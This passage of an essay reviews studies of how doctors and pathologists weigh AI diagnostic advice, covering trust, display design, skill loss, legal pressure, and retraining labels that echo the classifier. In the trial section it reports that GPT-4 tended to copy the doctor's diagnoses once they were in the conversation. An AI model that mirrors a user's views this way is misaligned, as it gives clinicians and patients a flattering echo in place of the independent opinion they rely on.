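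Results in medical imaging are roughly similar. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies in which clinicians looked for cancer. They found 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of the other cases with AI and 82% without it. According to the review, the overall difference was not statistically significant.

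### Too little trust and too much

These results seem to contradict each other, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and the physicians in Pakistan gave it too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations while others dismissed useful ones.

The method partly explains the loss. When researchers plant errors, anyone who gives the advice any weight will do worse on those cases, even someone who gives it the right weight. The loss shows that people use the advice, but whether they use it too much depends on how often real advice is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues' figures give a rough threshold. If standard predictions gain 4.4 points and biased ones lose 11.3, the advice does more harm than good once more than 28% of predictions are biased (4.4 / 15.7). A hospital whose AI was biased on 5%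 of cases would still benefit overall, although the patients in that 5% would be worse off.

The radiology experiment also shows that the same person can make both mistakes. A radiologist who gives the AI a quarter of the proper weight will benefit too little on X-rays where it has found something she missed, and will still be swayed too much on X-rays where it has found only what she had already seen. Telling her to trust the AI more would improve her judgement on the first group but worsen it on the second.

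The form of the advice may also matter. The radiologists saw a probability, which leaves room for doubt, while the mammogram readers saw a definite category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much this contributed.

An expert therefore needs a sense of when the AI's output reflects information she lacks. This is hard to develop for borderline atypia, because the output of a classifier trained on pathologists' labels will often reflect evidence she has already weighed, and she rarely finds out whether she or the classifier was right.

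### Designs that leave the judgement with the expert

If the trouble comes from how experts combine the AI's answer with their own, changing the display or the order of work might help.

The most obvious change is to have the expert record an opinion before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. After both sides had given their diagnoses, the program listed where they agreed and differed and set out evidence for and against each diagnosis. The doctors' average scores on the written cases were:

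| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did clearly better with AI than without it, whether they saw its analysis before or after giving their own answer. Earlier, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had found no significant benefit from plain access to GPT-4 on the same cases. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised this part of the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

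Answering first therefore did not make these doctors more accurate. It also created a problem: when the doctor's answer was already in the conversation, the AI tended to copy it, so the doctor got her own views back as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. Developers can avoid this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, then showing each the other's answer.

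Recording a first opinion does not prevent double-counting either. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read every X-ray without AI before reading it again with AI, and their answers helped to reveal the double-counting. Recording first opinions is still useful because the hospital then knows what its experts thought before they saw the AI's answer.

Warnings can make experts more critical. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. They also saw a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval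 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light works if the other models can detect the error. On a slide that divides pathologists, models that learned from the same divided profession might all rate a recommendation highly, and the light would then be green.

The most natural design for disputed cases is to show how a panel would split. Instead of "atypia", the screen might read "about six in ten pathologists would call this atypia", which a classifier trained on soft labels could estimate. The pathologist would learn that the slide is contentious and might ask a colleague or order another stain. The evidence is only indirect, and some of it is discouraging, because the AI's intermediate probabilities were the ones that made radiologists perform worse. They seem to have taken 40% as evidence for a finding when it mostly meant that the X-ray was hard to read. A statement about colleagues might be harder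 to misread this way, but someone would have to test it.

The software could also retrieve similar past slides, showing how pathologists labelled them and what happened to the patients. The pathologist would then compare them with her own slide, without the software suggesting a label for it. When a slide is disputed, the labels on similar past slides will be disputed too, so the patients' outcomes are more useful. The choice of slides can also steer her, since showing her five slides labelled atypia is in effect advising "atypia". This design, too, is supported more by reasoning than by trials with experts on contested cases.

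A program can argue for the label that the expert or the classifier rejected. Byun and Wilder found that asking GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer made its errors overlap less with people's, so this approach is promising where people and the program might make the same mistakes. Everett and colleagues' program listed the evidence against each diagnosis, but the trial did not test that feature separately. A related technique alters an image to show what would have made the classifier choose a different label. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 118 people in which such images improved understanding, trust and satisfaction more than two other kinds of explanation did. The participants were not experts, however, and greater trust is an improvement only if the classifier is reliable.

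The same review describes a less encouraging test of ordinary explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the areas behind its prediction. The gain from highlighting was too small to distinguish from chance.

Finally, the AI can check for omissions, pointing out only what the expert may have missed after she finishes her reading. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested this kind of help with emergency doctors looking for air around a collapsed lung. On subtle cases, the specialists' results improved by 42.6 points. Missing a faint line on an X-ray is a slip rather than a difference of opinion, and once someone points to the line, the doctor can usually see whether it is there. A pathologist might similarly miss a cluster of cells in a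 corner of the slide that she had not examined. After looking at it, she might still disagree with a colleague about what to call it.

| Design | Closest evidence from experiments | Cases in those experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Record the expert's view first | 82%, against 85% with AI first | Written cases with a scoring guide |
| Warn about doubtful advice | 7.6 points higher | Written cases with planted errors |
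| Show how a panel would split | Indirect | Radiology cases scored against a panel's average |
| Retrieve similar past cases | Little | – |
| Argue for the rejected label | Better understanding and trust among non-experts | Medical images, with no test of experts' accuracy |
| Check for omissions | 42.6 points higher for specialists on subtle cases | A condition that a scan can confirm |

None of these results comes from cases on which well-informed experts remain divided. Researchers have good reason to avoid such cases, since they can't score the answers, but they could count how often a design leads an expert to notice a feature she had missed or to order a test that settles the matter. They could also compare the reasons experts give before and after seeing the AI's advice. A design that made everyone agree would look successful by the usual measures, even if the experts had only copied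 that advice.

### Skill loss

Even good AI advice may leave experts performing worse when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible growths on the video. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

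The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned the skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. Showing how much of the fall was due to lost skill, and whether the loss lasts, would take a longer study in which some doctors worked without AI throughout.

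If pathologists lose skill in the same way, the arrangement becomes less safe over time. A hospital keeps a pathologist in charge to catch the classifier's mistakes, and she can do that only if she can read a slide without it. Reading some slides unaided every week would be a sensible precaution, though nobody knows how many she would need to read.

### Pressure from patients and courts

An expert who disagrees with the AI may also have to defend that choice to others. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", who recommended a common form of talking therapy. Participants could then ask an AI assistant for a second opinion, which either agreed or disagreed. They found the doctor's assessment more credible when the assistant agreed. Disagreement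 made them see more medical uncertainty and made the doctor seem lazier.

Dr. Alex was a chatbot, because the researchers could not have got dozens of real doctors to behave identically. The effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. The subject was everyday stress, so patients facing surgery might react differently. The researchers suggest that doctors should raise the disagreement themselves and explain a likely reason for it, such as the AI having learned from patients unlike this one.

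When experts disagree about a label, patients who come away less certain may have understood their situation correctly. If pathologists would disagree about a woman's slide, she should know that before she agrees to an operation. But she may blame her doctor for the uncertainty, which gives the doctor a reason to hide it or to go along with the software.

Courts may also discourage doctors from disagreeing with AI. On 23 November 2026 Axios reported on researchers who had presented malpractice cases to mock juries. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, doctors who had disagreed with AI could be more likely to lose. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI risk*, link this to a widespread assumption that AI is never wrong. The effect in court could be smaller, because mock jurors decide invented cases and real juries hear more evidence,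 but even a few real losses could make doctors cautious.

A doctor who follows an AI tool's advice still risks being held liable. The head of an industry coalition told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most American states the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association asked for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. That seems fair to doctors whose hospitals make them use a faulty tool. But unless such a law also protected doctors who overruled the software for good reasons, it could make following the software an even safer choice.

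This pressure would do most damage in disputed cases. If a pathologist calls a borderline slide benign when the classifier labelled it "atypia", and the patient later develops cancer, a lawyer can produce both the classifier's record and a qualified expert who would have chosen "atypia". A pathologist who foresees this has a strong reason to write "atypia" whatever she thinks of the slide, and if she does so for that reason, the classifier has in effect made the decision.

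### When new labels copy the model

Hospitals often retrain a classifier on recent cases, using the diagnoses their experts recorded. If those experts saw the classifier's advice, some of the new labels partly reflect it.

Suppose 60% of pathologists, working alone, would call a certain kind of slide atypia, and the classifier labels all such slides atypia. Suppose also that a quarter of the pathologists who would have said "benign" change their minds when they see this. The recorded labels are now 70% atypia. Three things appear to have improved:

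- The classifier matches the experts on 70% of these slides instead of 60%.
- Two pathologists chosen at random agree 58% of the time instead of 52%.
- A new classifier trained on soft labels reports 70% atypia, so it seems to have found stronger evidence.

Nobody has learned anything about the slides. If the higher figure persuades more doubters, or if trainees learn the category from these labels, the next set of labels will be even more one-sided. The Dawid-Skene method would worsen this, because it infers accuracy from agreement and would give the most weight to the pathologists who copied the classifier most closely. Software that predicts disagreement to arrange second opinions would also find less and less of it.

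This could happen even where experts resist advice. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study underweighted the AI's predictions, but their probability estimates still moved 18.3% closer to the AI's without becoming more accurate on average. Labels collected from them while they could see those predictions would have made the AI look better than labels collected without them.

A classifier's advice has less influence on outcome labels than on experts' opinions. Where those opinions are the only labels, the hospital has to keep some of them free of that influence. It can store each pathologist's first opinion alongside the final diagnosis, and mark which labels came after she had seen advice. It can also have pathologists read a random sample of slides without AI, which would give them practice as well.

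The radiology experiment offers some reassurance that earlier AI advice does not influence such readings. When radiologists saw the same X-ray again without AI, at least two weeks after seeing it with AI, their answers did not shift towards the earlier prediction. But that was after only a few sessions. A pathologist who has used the same classifier for five years may have absorbed its standard for atypia. In that case, her reading without the software would no longer show what she would have thought before it was introduced.
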